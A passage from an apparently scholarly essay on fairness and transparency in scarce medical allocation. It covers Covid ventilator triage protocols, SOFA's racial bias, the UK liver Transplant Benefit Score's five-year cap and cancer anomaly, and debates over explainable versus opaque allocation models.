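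By 25 March NICE had changed its advice to say that staff should use the scale only as part of a wider assessment, and not for younger people or people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism (NICE, 2020). Lintern (2020) called the change a U-turn. NICE's reply to the National Autistic Society, which a public inquiry later released, thanked the charity for pointing out a consequence that "was not intended" (Chrisp, 2024). NICE clarified the advice again on 31 March, and Mencap (2020), a learning disability charity, understood the final version to mean that staff should never use the scale on anyone under 65.

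The complaint was about a bad reason, but that reason got into the guideline because the people affected had no say in it. NICE normally consults before it publishes, but it acknowledged that it could not follow its standard process this time. The charities spotted the mistake almost at once, so phoning any of them beforehand would probably have been enough to catch it. *NICE amends Covid-19 critical care guideline after judicial review challenge*, by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, credits the legal challenge for the changes, while NICE cited the concerns of patient groups and new advice from frailty specialists. Either way, people outside NICE got the rule changed, which they could do because NICE had published it.

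### Two rulings in Germany

Germany had no statute on triage in 2020, and its doctors relied on recommendations from their professional societies, which gave priority to patients with the best chance of surviving. The recommendations ruled out disability as a criterion but treated severe additional illness and frailty as signs of a poor chance of survival. Nine people with disabilities and chronic illnesses asked the Federal Constitutional Court to intervene, arguing that parliament had left them unprotected.

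The court agreed with them in an order published on 28 December 2021. It held that parliament had breached the constitutional ban on disadvantaging people because of disability, and told parliament to act without delay. The court accepted that doctors may rank patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, but it was concerned that doctors under pressure would assume that a disabled patient had a poor chance. It let parliament choose the remedy, which could be a rule about criteria, a procedure such as requiring several doctors to decide together, or training.

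Parliament did most of this in a law that took effect in December 2022. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. Two specialists had to agree, with a third to settle disagreements, and if a patient had a disability, they had to take into account the view of someone with expertise in it. The law also forbade doctors to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival, which the Pittsburgh policy allowed.

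This time doctors challenged the law, arguing that it interfered with their professional freedom. In an order published on 4 November 2025, the court declared the triage rules void. It found that they restricted that freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them, because they dealt with the effects of a pandemic and not with fighting the disease itself. The power to make such rules belongs to the sixteen German states.

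The second ruling decided who may write the rule. Although it is sometimes described as a reversal of the first, it did not withdraw the duty to protect disabled patients or find that the 2022 criteria were wrong. The 2021 case was mainly about reasons, and about whether a professional society's promise to ignore disability was enough protection. The 2025 case was about authority, which Lazar treats as a separate requirement from good procedure. It did not involve the usual complaints about outcomes, secrecy, voice or appeals. The rule was careful and had safeguards for the people most at risk, but it failed because the parliament that passed it lacked the authority to do so.

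### SOFA and race

Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) checked SOFA against the records of 113,158 patients, about a quarter of them Black, who had sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients, an error nobody could have found by reading a protocol. When the researchers sorted the patients into the priority bands of a popular protocol, the error kept 9.4 per cent of the Black patients, about 2,600 people, out of the top priority group. William Miller and colleagues found the same overestimate for Black patients that year in about 112,000 intensive-care admissions.

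Creatinine seems to be part of the cause, as it was for women on the liver list. SOFA adds up to four points for failing kidneys, whether they failed this week or have worked badly for years. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans. Leaving creatinine out reduced the error in Ashana's study.

This complaint was about outcomes, since the protocols that used SOFA were often public and chance of survival is about as acceptable as any reason for a triage decision. Researchers needed tens of thousands of patient records to show that SOFA measured that chance less well for one group, which supports Heinrichs's view that whoever chooses a criterion should have to measure its effects. SOFA was also a weak predictor of death from Covid. Robert Raschke and colleagues studied 675 ventilated patients and found that, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the one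 who died had the higher score only 59 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and a prediction based on age alone was right 66 per cent of the time.

The University of Pittsburgh team rewrote its policy in response. Its new version, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), recommends replacing SOFA with LAPS2, a score derived statistically from hospital records. In Ashana's study, LAPS2 ordered patients correctly 76 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for SOFA, though it too overestimated Black patients' deaths. The new policy ignores life expectancy beyond one year. It subtracts a point for frontline essential workers, including bus drivers, and another for people from the most deprived neighbourhoods.

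E now moves from the orange group to the front of the queue without being any less ill. Suppose LAPS2 puts E's risk of dying in hospital at 35 per cent, which adds 2 points. The heart failure now adds none, because E should live for more than a year. E loses one point for driving a bus and, if E lives in a poor district, loses another, which leaves 0 points. (The policy describes its scale as running from 1 to 8, but *Simulating crisis triage* shows that the deductions can take a patient down to −1.) F and G have 3 points each if their risk of dying in hospital is 60 per cent.

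Of the two corrections for inequality, fixing a score that exaggerates a group's risk of dying is much easier to justify. It should save more lives, because the ventilators go to people who are likelier to survive than the hospital thought. But even a perfectly accurate score would rank poor patients lower on average, since poverty makes people ill, and correcting for that can lead to more deaths. Under the new policy, a patient from a deprived neighbourhood with a 45 per cent risk of dying ties with a patient from elsewhere whose risk is 10 per cent, and gets the ventilator if younger.

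Holzer, Biller-Andorno and Baumann (2024), in *The role of social justice in triage revisited*, review the arguments over whether to accept extra deaths for the sake of social justice. Some philosophers hold that a triage team should not cause even one extra death to remedy an injustice it did not create, so that 1,001 deaths are worse than 1,000 whoever dies. Others would ignore small differences in survival but not large ones, which gives disadvantaged patients a better chance while causing few extra deaths. Holzer and colleagues think that the extra deaths can be acceptable if the injustice is severe enough, and that the answer may differ between a brief emergency and a scheme that will run for years. That seems right, but it gives hospitals no threshold for severity. Somebody with the authority to do so has to choose the number of points and defend that choice to the patient whose risk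 was 10 per cent.

### The same patient in another state

E's odds could also have been better in another state, because several states divided the same SOFA score into different bands. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* describes the bands for three of them.

| Protocol | First priority | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2020 | 0–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
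| New York, 2015 | 0–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more | – |
| Maryland, 2021 | 0–8 | 9–11 | 12–14 | 15 or more |
| Colorado, 2020 | 0–5 | 6–9 | 10–12 | 13 or more |

E's score of 8 falls in the best band in Maryland and the second band everywhere else. A score of 12 falls in the bottom band in New York and Pittsburgh but not in Maryland or Colorado. *Winning the Lottery* compares six protocols. All six used SOFA, but three excluded some patients outright and two considered pregnancy.

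Differences between triage protocols affect who gets a ventilator. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the records of the same critically ill patients. One guideline put 4.3 per cent of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9 per cent, and the patients in the two groups were substantially different. Both guidelines put slightly more non-White patients in the lowest priority group.

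Surveys found the same variety, along with some secrecy. Gina Piscitello and colleagues found public guidelines from only 26 states in May 2020, and 15 of those states used SOFA for initial ranking. Armand Antommaria and colleagues asked the directors of American bioethics programmes about their hospitals' triage policies that spring. More than half of the hospitals had no policy yet, and seven had one they could not share. Among the 26 policies the researchers obtained, nearly all considered how much a patient would benefit, half considered age, and about a third used a lottery.

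Variation isn't necessarily unfair, since on Daniels's view two states can reach different rankings by a fair process. But many of these rules had hardly any process behind them. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care* describes how two ethicists and three intensive-care doctors at the University of Miami refined their policy over videoconference in March and April 2020, starting from an unfinished draft for Ebola. A working group wrote the University of California's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) "carefully but expeditiously" and expected to revise it after the public had commented. A patient who ranked lower in one state than in another could fairly complain about lack of voice, because in most places no one had asked the public which rule it wanted.

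The evidence did not justify the differences either. Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, reviewed 52 triage protocols and found that few predicted death well. An Ontario protocol for an influenza pandemic assigned the patients with the worst prospects to palliative care only. In the studies that tested it, between 27 and 75 per cent of patients in that group survived. A SOFA score above 11 was the most common reason for exclusion, but hospital mortality among patients with such scores ranged from zero to 59 per cent.

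### What people in Maryland said beforehand

Maryland is the main American exception. Years before Covid, Lee Daugherty Biddison, a critical-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues held 15 half-day forums around the state, with 324 participants. Some forums were for the general public and others for health and disaster workers. Participants imagined an influenza pandemic with too few ventilators and discussed six principles for allocating them in small groups: the chance of surviving the illness, the years of life afterwards, youth, usefulness in the emergency, a lottery, and first come, first served. They filled in a survey before and after.

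Participants preferred to give priority to people with the best chance of surviving in the short and long term, but did not want survival to be the only consideration. They disagreed with the experts most about taking a ventilator away from someone already using it. Many were not persuaded by the usual view among ethicists that this is no worse than withholding the ventilator in the first place.

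The University of Pittsburgh says that "extensive consultation with citizens" informed its policy, citing the early Maryland forums. A few small forums in one state therefore supplied much of the public input behind a rule that hundreds of hospitals across the country adopted. That is better than no public input, but nobody in North Carolina had authorised the participants to represent them.

Participants also thought long-term survival should count, but in a later dispute the Office for Civil Rights had Utah remove it. Officials may have overridden the public, or a mostly healthy public may have undervalued people with shorter lives. The second reading is more plausible for crude lists like Alabama's than for life expectancy, since the forums at least heard the arguments about life expectancy and the federal settlements were private. But general forums can easily miss a small group's objection.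 It takes someone who uses a wheelchair, or whose brother does not speak, to notice how a frailty scale or a coma scale will count against disabled patients, and a random sample of 324 people may not include that person. A fair process probably needs to consult the groups a rule will rank lowest as well as the general public.

### Whether there was time

Hospitals could answer most of these complaints by saying that patients were about to die and there was no time for a debate. This is a good answer for single cases. If E had the right to argue about the value of three years of life before anyone else could have the ventilator, the delay could kill G, so the Pittsburgh policy was right to limit urgent appeals to errors that someone can check in minutes. An instrumentalist such as Arneson would agree, and a defender of process should too.

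Lack of time is a weak defence of the rules themselves. Alabama's criteria were ten years old. Researchers had been publishing pandemic triage protocols since at least 2005, and the hospitals that had no policy in March 2020 were short of time because they had not prepared one in the previous fifteen years. The Maryland forums show that ordinary people can discuss a protocol in half a day. During the emergency itself, NICE needed only five days to hear the objections and correct its advice.

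Debating rules beforehand has its own weaknesses, though. Alabama's rule was public for a decade before a complaint got it withdrawn, presumably because few people read plans for disasters that may never come. And no one at a forum in 2015 could have known how badly SOFA would perform in a disease that did not yet exist. Someone therefore needs to check a rule made in advance against patients' results once the emergency begins, and have the power to change it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* (2026) similarly recommended a published framework for allocating intensive care across the United Kingdom, drawn up with extensive public involvement and rehearsed in pandemic exercises. It also recommended that the framework set out what triggers its use, and that officials keep reviewing it against current patient data while it is in force.

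Anyone who objects to a patient's place in the queue should be able to raise the objection with someone, even if not with the triage officer at the time. The 2021 revision of Pittsburgh's triage protocol added a regular review by people outside the triage team, who look for unintended disparities by race, income and disability. This helps, but patients and their families have no right to submit anything to the reviewers.

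### If a learned model supplied the score

A hospital could replace SOFA with a machine-learned model and leave the rest of the protocol unchanged. A review by Fiest and colleagues found one such model that ordered patients correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the best simple score tested alongside it. In triage, that difference could mean several more survivors for every few hundred patients. The comparison of LAPS2 with SOFA also suggests that a score built from data can be fairer than one written by experts. The disputes of 2020 are not a reason to reject learned models as such.

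The disputes do suggest that objections to a learned model would be harder to make. A family could see that SOFA counts speech and creatinine, and the advocates in Utah could ask for an adjustment to a particular item. A learned model may have no such item to challenge. Deleting "disability" from its inputs might achieve little, because the model could infer disability from old prescriptions or years of test results. Patient groups would need figures comparing the model's predictions with actual deaths among people like them, as Ashana's team produced for SOFA, and only the hospital or the developer would have the data. For small groups, such as adults with Down's syndrome, there may be too few cases to tell whether the predictions are accurate.

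Pittsburgh's urgent appeal would also lose much of its value. The triage team can add up E's SOFA points again and may find a mistake, but rerunning the same model on the same data will normally give the same number. An appeal could still catch wrong inputs, such as another patient's blood results, if E's doctor can see which inputs the model used.

It is also uncertain whether a learned model would satisfy the demand for "individualized assessment" in the American settlements. It takes more of E's particulars into account than SOFA does, so in one sense its assessment is more individualized. But its prediction for E is still based on what happened to other people, and it cannot account for the fact that the man in the next bed has never spoken unless someone has recorded it. The most sensible reading of the demand is that a doctor must be able to correct the score for a fact that it handles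 badly, and must record why. Germany's short-lived requirement to bring in someone who understood the patient's disability would have served the same purpose.

If doctors stopped treating patients with severe disabilities sooner than other patients, more of those patients died, and a model trained on the records will predict that similar patients tend to die. Its predictions may look accurate when researchers test them on patients from the same hospitals, because the same doctors made the same choices. If the hospital then refuses these patients ventilators, their deaths will seem to confirm the predictions. SOFA can hide this problem too, but it is not retrained on recent deaths.

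## Publicity and explanation

Charities and disability groups got the frailty scale and Alabama's criteria changed because they could read them. A hospital can publish a nine-point scale easily enough. When the rule is a statistical model, "publish it" could mean disclosing any of six things:

1. that the service uses an algorithm;
2. the algorithm's aim, such as gaining the most survival from each liver;
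3. its target variable, the quantity it really predicts;
4. the weight it gives to each piece of information;
5. how it behaves for a particular patient, including what would change that patient's score;
6. its inner workings, meaning the code and the data behind it.

In Britain's liver scheme, patients would have learned more from the third item than from the sixth, although one might expect the later items to be the most informative.

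### The Transplant Benefit Score

Before March 2018, a British liver usually went to the transplant centre for the region it came from, and the centre picked the patient who seemed to need it most. In 2013 NHSBT set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit, as NHSBT recounts in its allocation policy. The result was the Transplant Benefit Score:

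score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe two models built from national registry data, one for each term in the subtraction. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the scheme began with 28 variables, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor. The current policy lists 22, including the patient's age, diagnosis and blood results and the donor's age and cause of death. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the computer recalculates every patient's score for each liver.

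"Expected survival" sounds like the rest of a person's life, but the score looks only five years ahead. A patient whom a transplant would keep alive for forty years gets credit for five of them at most. The developers chose five years because they had the data for it and lacked longer follow-up, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

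Two invented patients show what this does. H is 30 and would live another 30 years on average with a new liver, or 6 without one. J is 62 and would live 14 years with a new liver, or 2.5 without. If a person's yearly risk of death stays constant and their average survival is *m* years, they can expect to live *m*(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)) of the next *T* years. The gain from a transplant then depends on how far ahead the model looks:

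| Years counted | Gain for H, aged 30 | Gain for J, aged 62 | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | J |
| 10 | 3.6 years | 4.7 years | J |
| 20 | 8.8 years | 8.1 years | H |
| No limit | 24 years | 11.5 years | H |

A transplant would give H more than twice as many extra years as J, yet the model ranks J first. H will probably survive much of the next five years without one, and most of H's gain comes after that, in years the model does not count. With these numbers, H overtakes J only when the cap reaches about 17 years. Real risks are not constant, so that figure deserves little weight, but doubling the cap to ten years might change less than the cap's critics hope.

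The cap also makes the ranking depend almost entirely on how long patients would survive without a transplant. About 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years, so capped survival with a transplant, the first half of the subtraction, is around 4.5 years for almost everyone. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a score designed to measure benefit mostly measures need. This departs from the principle the service announced, though someone who wants the sickest to go first may be content with it.

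### What patients could find out

In 2015, a patient group warned through official channels that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients had to gain, and that the proposed model did not account for how many more years a young person loses by dying. NHSBT launched the scheme with the cap in 2018 and kept the cap when it revised the score in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect was.

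So at least one group knew the target variable and raised the right objection three years early. Disclosure made that objection possible, but it still changed nothing. Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition covers the rationale as well as the decision, and NHSBT could have publicly stated and defended the rationale that "we only have five years of data". It might even have persuaded people in 2015, but it was bound to weaken as the data accumulated.

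The general public learned less than the patient group. The scheme's web page, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, explains that the score helps to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit, but gives no formula or weights. Neither the page nor the full 25-page allocation policy mentions the cap. The policy lists the variables, including whether the patient is in hospital, although NHS Blood and Transplant set that factor to zero for patients without cancer in May 2023, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The policy also states that a patient's weight must be within 20 kilograms of the donor's, but even a careful reader could not work out from it why a 30-year-old ranks below a 62-year-old.

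Sarah Meredith tried to find out how the score worked. She was 31 and had cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions when the Financial Times told her story in November 2023. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she discovered the score by accident, that her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it, and that the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. No doctor could override the score, and she could not appeal against it. Eventually she found a web app from a team led by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, that calculates the score from a patient's details. The app showed her how badly the score treated younger patients. She could understand this without training in survival analysis once outsiders had given her a way to see what the formula did with a case like hers.

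Others reached the same conclusion. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. Attia and colleagues reported a slightly more limited finding in a 2024 modelling study of the score, published in a Lancet journal and quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The score predicted more benefit for older patients, including some not ill enough to qualify for the British list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. That is hard to defend on grounds of benefit. It is also hard to defend on grounds of urgency, unless age alone makes an older patient's death much more imminent.

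PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed between the ages of 20 and 40. According to its *national liver offering scheme patient survey*, some of these patients reported in 2022 that people were telling them the scheme put them at a disadvantage. The scheme's monitoring committee had flagged no such concern. The rumour turned out to be right, at least about age. Patients heard about this disadvantage by word of mouth, although the service could have measured it and told them.

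### A formula that anyone could read

The liver score uses regression models whose coefficients a statistician can read line by line, so it is not a black box in the usual sense. Even so, its worst technical fault went undetected for years.

For roughly the first three years of the scheme, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. The model of survival without a transplant predicted that a patient would live longer with cancer than without it, other things being equal. The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different data, and the cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could have been reasonable for its own group, but the fault appeared only when the score ranked the two groups against each other. Researchers couldn't find it by reading either set of coefficients and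 had to run the same simulated patients through both models.

The monitoring committee saw the symptom much sooner because it counted offers. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a May 2020 committee paper from NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), records that the committee had raised concerns by November 2019 about how many livers the scheme was offering to cancer patients. NHSBT introduced new estimates almost three years later, in October 2022. Raj and colleagues defended the score in The Lancet, arguing that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That could justify making some cancer patients wait, but not predicting that cancer will prolong their lives. In April 2025 seven patient organisations were still asking whether the correction had worked.

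Even a published formula may differ from the software in use. On 11 September 2019, when NHSBT updated its kidney and pancreas schemes, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that altered how many patients appeared on the list for each liver. Patients could not have detected the change by reading the formula. NHSBT removed it eight days later.

### The defence that fewer people died

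NHSBT's answer to these criticisms, that the scheme saved lives, is a serious one. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation, run before the launch, in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list. Narayanan and colleagues, like the patient organisations, accept that later studies confirmed an improvement. If more people would have died under the old system, Meredith's complaint has to be weighed against the complaints they would have had.

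NHSBT's own figures are less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults joining the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The two-year figure was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 per cent since. It is also hard to tell how many lives the formula itself saved, because the scheme began sharing livers nationally on the same day that it introduced the score, and the pandemic then caused disruption. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from national sharing or from a better measure of need.

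The defence of the score does not address the failure to explain it. Nobody has argued that omitting any mention of the five-year cap from the policy saved any patients, and an explanation in 2018 might have got the age problem fixed sooner.

### The 2025 review

NHSBT reviewed the whole scheme in 2025 to decide whether to keep or change it. The British Liver Trust expected a final report by the summer, but a draft was still circulating in late September, when the charity published its response in PSC Support's *NLOS*. According to that response, the draft recommended:

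- no longer using age as an unadjusted variable;
- measuring need by more than the risk of death, possibly including quality of life;
- replacing the score with a simpler one, with transparent data and calculations, that NHSBT could change quickly;
- providing a tool for working out a patient's priority score;
- letting patients appeal against their priority (the existing appeals panel hears cases about joining the list).

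The calculator would be an official version of what Harrison's team had built from outside. PSC Support considers the calculator a precondition for appeals and is surely right, since patients cannot sensibly challenge a number they have never seen. The charity also noted that NHSBT had agreed to some changes to the scheme more than five years earlier and had still not made them.

The review committee finished its work by December 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation, but gave no date for a new score. Rowe had co-authored the published criticisms on both cancer and age. As of late 2026, NHSBT seems not to have replaced the Transplant Benefit Score.

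It moved faster on hearts. On 2 December 2026 it announced that urgent children would get priority over adults for suitable adult hearts from the following week, and it expected a third more child heart transplants as a result. Children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults, and doctors, families and members of parliament had pressed for a change, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The two cases differ in many ways, and sick children attract sympathy that adults with liver disease do not. But "five times as long" is also easy to understand and repeat in a debate. For years liver patients had nothing as simple to cite, because the evidence about age was contained in a formula.

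### London's case for accuracy

Suppose NHSBT's next score were a neural network that nobody could explain. Alex John London argued in a 2019 article that this need not matter much in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also led medicine badly astray, because theories about the body are often incomplete or wrong. On this view, careful testing of whether a treatment works is what protects patients. London therefore wants regulators to ask whether a model is accurate for its intended task, and not to insist on an interpretable one that performs worse.

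In their reply, Rueda and colleagues, whose main example is liver transplantation, accept that accuracy matters for justice, since a service that predicts badly wastes livers. But refusing someone a scarce good differs from prescribing a drug. The person who takes lithium without an explanation is the one who hopes to benefit from it. When a model ranks J above H, H loses out so that J can benefit, and H has a claim to know that the ranking was free of bias and that somebody can answer for it. One of the article's five closing recommendations is that when a model cannot be explained, the institution should give explanations of its own.

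The Transplant Benefit Score poses a problem for both sides. London's test would have revealed the cancer anomaly if applied strictly. The task was to rank all the patients together, and a model that ranks one group wrongly is inaccurate for that task, however well each half performs alone. But his test would not have revealed the problem with the cap. A model can predict five-year survival perfectly and still rank J above H, because the problem is the choice to predict five-year survival.

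A defender of London could reply that the service should have validated the score against its declared aim of maximizing total years of life gained. That is a good reply, but in making it the defender concedes the main point, that people outside the service have to know both the aim and the target variable to demand the right validation.

The explainable models that Rueda and colleagues demand are also not enough on their own. They make an explanation possible, but someone must still be responsible for giving it. NHSBT had an explainable model for eight years, and patients still could not get an explanation. The cancer anomaly persisted even though the model's coefficients were readable, and the people who could read them were not the people Meredith asked.

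Their fallback is more useful than their main demand. An institution can state its aim, the target variable, why it chose that variable, and the results for different groups, even if the model is opaque. In the liver case, these statements would have exposed the age problem, and figures on offers did expose the cancer problem. It would make sense to require institutional explanations first, for every model, and to treat interpretability as an additional safeguard.

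Interpretability is still useful as a safeguard. Narayanan and colleagues describe a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have denied these patients the care that had protected them. Developers caught the mistake before anyone used the model, and they are more likely to catch similar mistakes if they can see which factors lower the predicted risk.

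### Whether opaque models are more accurate

London and Rueda's dispute matters in practice only if the service must give up accuracy to get an explanation. Often it gives up little. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard and fairly readable method, for predicting medical outcomes. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average. It did better in those with a high risk of bias, which suggests that some of its reputation came from poor tests. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem with a model that graphs the effect of each factor, and it was about as accurate as the opaque methods they tried.

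Both findings are old for AI research, and neither implies that a readable model will always perform as well as a learned one. Learned models have a clearer advantage with scans, doctors' notes and long series of measurements than with a table of twenty blood results. But liver scores mostly use such tables, and there DynaMELD, a much newer model, barely improved on MELD 3.0.

The British score suggests that complexity can make a score harder to explain without making it more accurate. Its developers originally chose the variables for their clinical relevance alone. NHSBT's statisticians tested them on newer data in 2020. In the model of survival after a transplant for patients without cancer, only five of the 23 patient and donor variables were statistically significant. A variable can help slightly without reaching significance, but the result suggests that a score much closer to MELD in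 length might have done nearly as well, and patients could have checked it by hand.

A service that wants to adopt an opaque model should therefore have to show how many more lives it would save than the best interpretable model built from the same data. Comparing it with the current formula is too easy a test. If the opaque model would save thirty more lives a year, the service should probably adopt it and explain the rest of the allocation process, and much of the public would agree, given how people weigh accuracy in medicine. The interpretable model is the better choice if the gain is only a fraction of a per cent on a measure of correct ordering.

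### What disclosure costs

The usual objection to publishing weights is that people will game them, and doctors have done so. In 2003, three Chicago hospitals paid to settle claims that they had put patients in intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the liver transplant list. In Germany, investigators found in 2012 that doctors in Göttingen had reported dialysis that never took place, which raises a patient's MELD score. The number of deceased donors in Germany fell by about a quarter between 2011 and 2013, and the scandal very likely contributed.

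Secrecy would have been a poor defence in either country. Patients can't fake a bilirubin result, but transplant doctors can falsify records, and they will learn what raises a score even if the service never publishes it. A service does better to avoid inputs that a doctor can change at will, such as whether the patient is in hospital, and to check the rest against laboratory records. The objection is stronger for housing, where a score may depend on what applicants report about themselves, and applicants who know the points for each answer have a reason to misreport. There it may be reasonable to publish the criteria but show the exact points only to auditors or elected representatives, which Lazar's account allows.

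Privacy limits what a service can tell one patient about another. Only about 1,100 people joined the British liver list in the year to March 2025. If NHSBT told H that the liver went to a 62-year-old with a particular blood group and a rare disease, H might recognise J from the clinic. A donor's age, cause of death and date of death could let a reader of the local newspaper identify the donor. The service can avoid most of this by explaining H's rank using H's own details. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed "counterfactual explanations", which tell a person what would have had to be different for the result to change. H could learn that a 30-year-old with H's other blood results would need a much higher bilirubin to receive an offer, and see the range of scores at which livers have recently gone to other people. This method also works for opaque models, because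 it only requires running the model again with different inputs.

Explanations can distress the patients who receive them, which discussions of transparency tend to overlook. Half of the Transplant Benefit Score is a forecast of how soon someone will die without a new liver. Some patients will want to know that number, and others will dread it. One former patient told the charities that, after a couple of years on the list, they had secretly planned to kill themselves if life got any worse. A service should offer patients their scores when a doctor is available to talk, and should not post scores to a patient portal unless the patient has asked for them.

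### Who should be told what

These drawbacks are reasons to vary what a service discloses according to who is asking. The British experience is also a reason to add results for different groups to the original six items, because offers and waiting times revealed faults that the formula did not.

| What to disclose | To whom | What it would have done in the liver scheme |
|---|---|---|
| That a score exists, and its aim | Every patient, on joining the list | Meredith would not have found out by accident |
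| The target variable, the reason for it, and replies to objections | The public | NHSBT would have had to defend the cap in 2018 |
| The weights | The public, or auditors where people can easily fake the inputs | Patient groups could have disputed how much age counted |
| How the score behaves for one patient | That patient, if they want it, and their doctors | Meredith's doctors could have answered her |
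| Offers, deaths and waiting times by age and diagnosis | The public | The cancer and age problems would have been visible early |
| Code and data | Independent researchers, in confidence | Someone could have checked the running software against the policy |

The second and fifth rows have the best support because the two largest faults were there, and neither row requires an explainable model or reveals anything about an individual. The case for publishing weights is reasonable but weaker, because it depends on someone outside the service having the skill to use them, as Harrison's team did. Open code is mainly useful to the people who check on patients' behalf, rather than to patients directly.

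NHSBT could easily have done all of this in Meredith's case, in terms she would have understood. A doctor could have told her that the score counts only the next five years, and that younger patients tend to rank lower because they are more likely to survive that long without a transplant. The doctor could have added that NHSBT chose five years because its data went no further, and that a patient group had objected.

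## Relevant reasons and who sets them

Even if a doctor had explained to Meredith why the scheme ranked her low, she could still have objected that the reason was a bad one. The relevance condition addresses this objection. A relevant reason for putting one claimant ahead of another is a fact about them that bears on what the good is for, and that fair-minded people could agree should count, even if they would give it different weights. Expected survival with a new liver is a relevant reason in this sense, but religion is not.

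The people who adopt a model have to supply the relevant reasons for its rankings, because the model has none. They should be able to tell a person who was ranked lower which fact put someone else ahead, and why that fact should count. They cannot do this honestly if the model is built to predict the wrong outcome, if one of its inputs is a proxy for a factor they have ruled out, or if it uses a weight that nobody chose.

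### Bad reasons in accurate models

The British liver score had the wrong target variable because it counted only five years. Homelessness services in the United States have a similar problem. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* that federal policy directs these services to help the most vulnerable people, but measures their success by how many of the people they helped become homeless again. A model could predict that outcome very well and still rank people by how well they would do once housed, rather than by how badly off they would be without housing, as the policy intended.

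American heart allocation uses the treatment a patient is receiving as a stand-in for urgency, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022). This measurement can go wrong because a doctor who chooses a more aggressive treatment may also move the patient up the list.

A stand-in can also bring back a trait that everyone agreed to exclude. The American kidney transplant system gave priority to patients who had waited longest, and until 2014 it usually counted waiting time from the day a doctor put them on the list. Patients with good medical care joined the list earlier in their illness, and they were more often white, so this seemingly fair rule partly rewarded access to doctors. A learned model can pick up dozens of such stand-ins at once.

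The American index of kidney quality marked a kidney down more if the donor was African American than if the donor had diabetes, though no committee had decided that it should. Statisticians derived the index's weights from a regression on the results of nearly 70,000 transplants. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, from 2012, prints the coefficients. The predicted risk that the kidney would fail rose by about 14 per cent if the donor had diabetes and by about 20 per cent if the donor was African American. Race may have been a proxy for a gene variant that some Black donors carry and most do not. OPTN removed race from the index in 2024.

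A committee should not have to choose every number in a model. Nobody voted on the MELD score's creatinine coefficient of 9.57, and nobody should have, because it is an estimate that data can correct. But someone has to decide whether an input may count at all, and how much weight to give one aim against another, such as urgency against years of life gained. No data can show that these weights are wrong. An institution can choose them in open argument or have a model infer them from people's choices.

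### Ten years on kidneys

David G. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes the best-documented open argument, which produced the current American rule for allocating donor kidneys. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) began its review in 2003, when kidneys went mainly to whoever had waited longest. An old patient might die with decades of use left in a young donor's kidney, while a young patient might get a worn-out kidney and soon need another.

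The first plan was to rank patients by "life years from transplant", meaning how much longer each would live with the kidney than on dialysis. This is ranking by gain, as in the case of the two beds. In February 2007 several hundred surgeons, nurses, patients and donors met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the plan. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), a transcript with the same title as the book, records the forecast they saw, in which people in their twenties would get 23 per cent of kidneys instead of 7 per cent and people in their fifties would lose about half their share.

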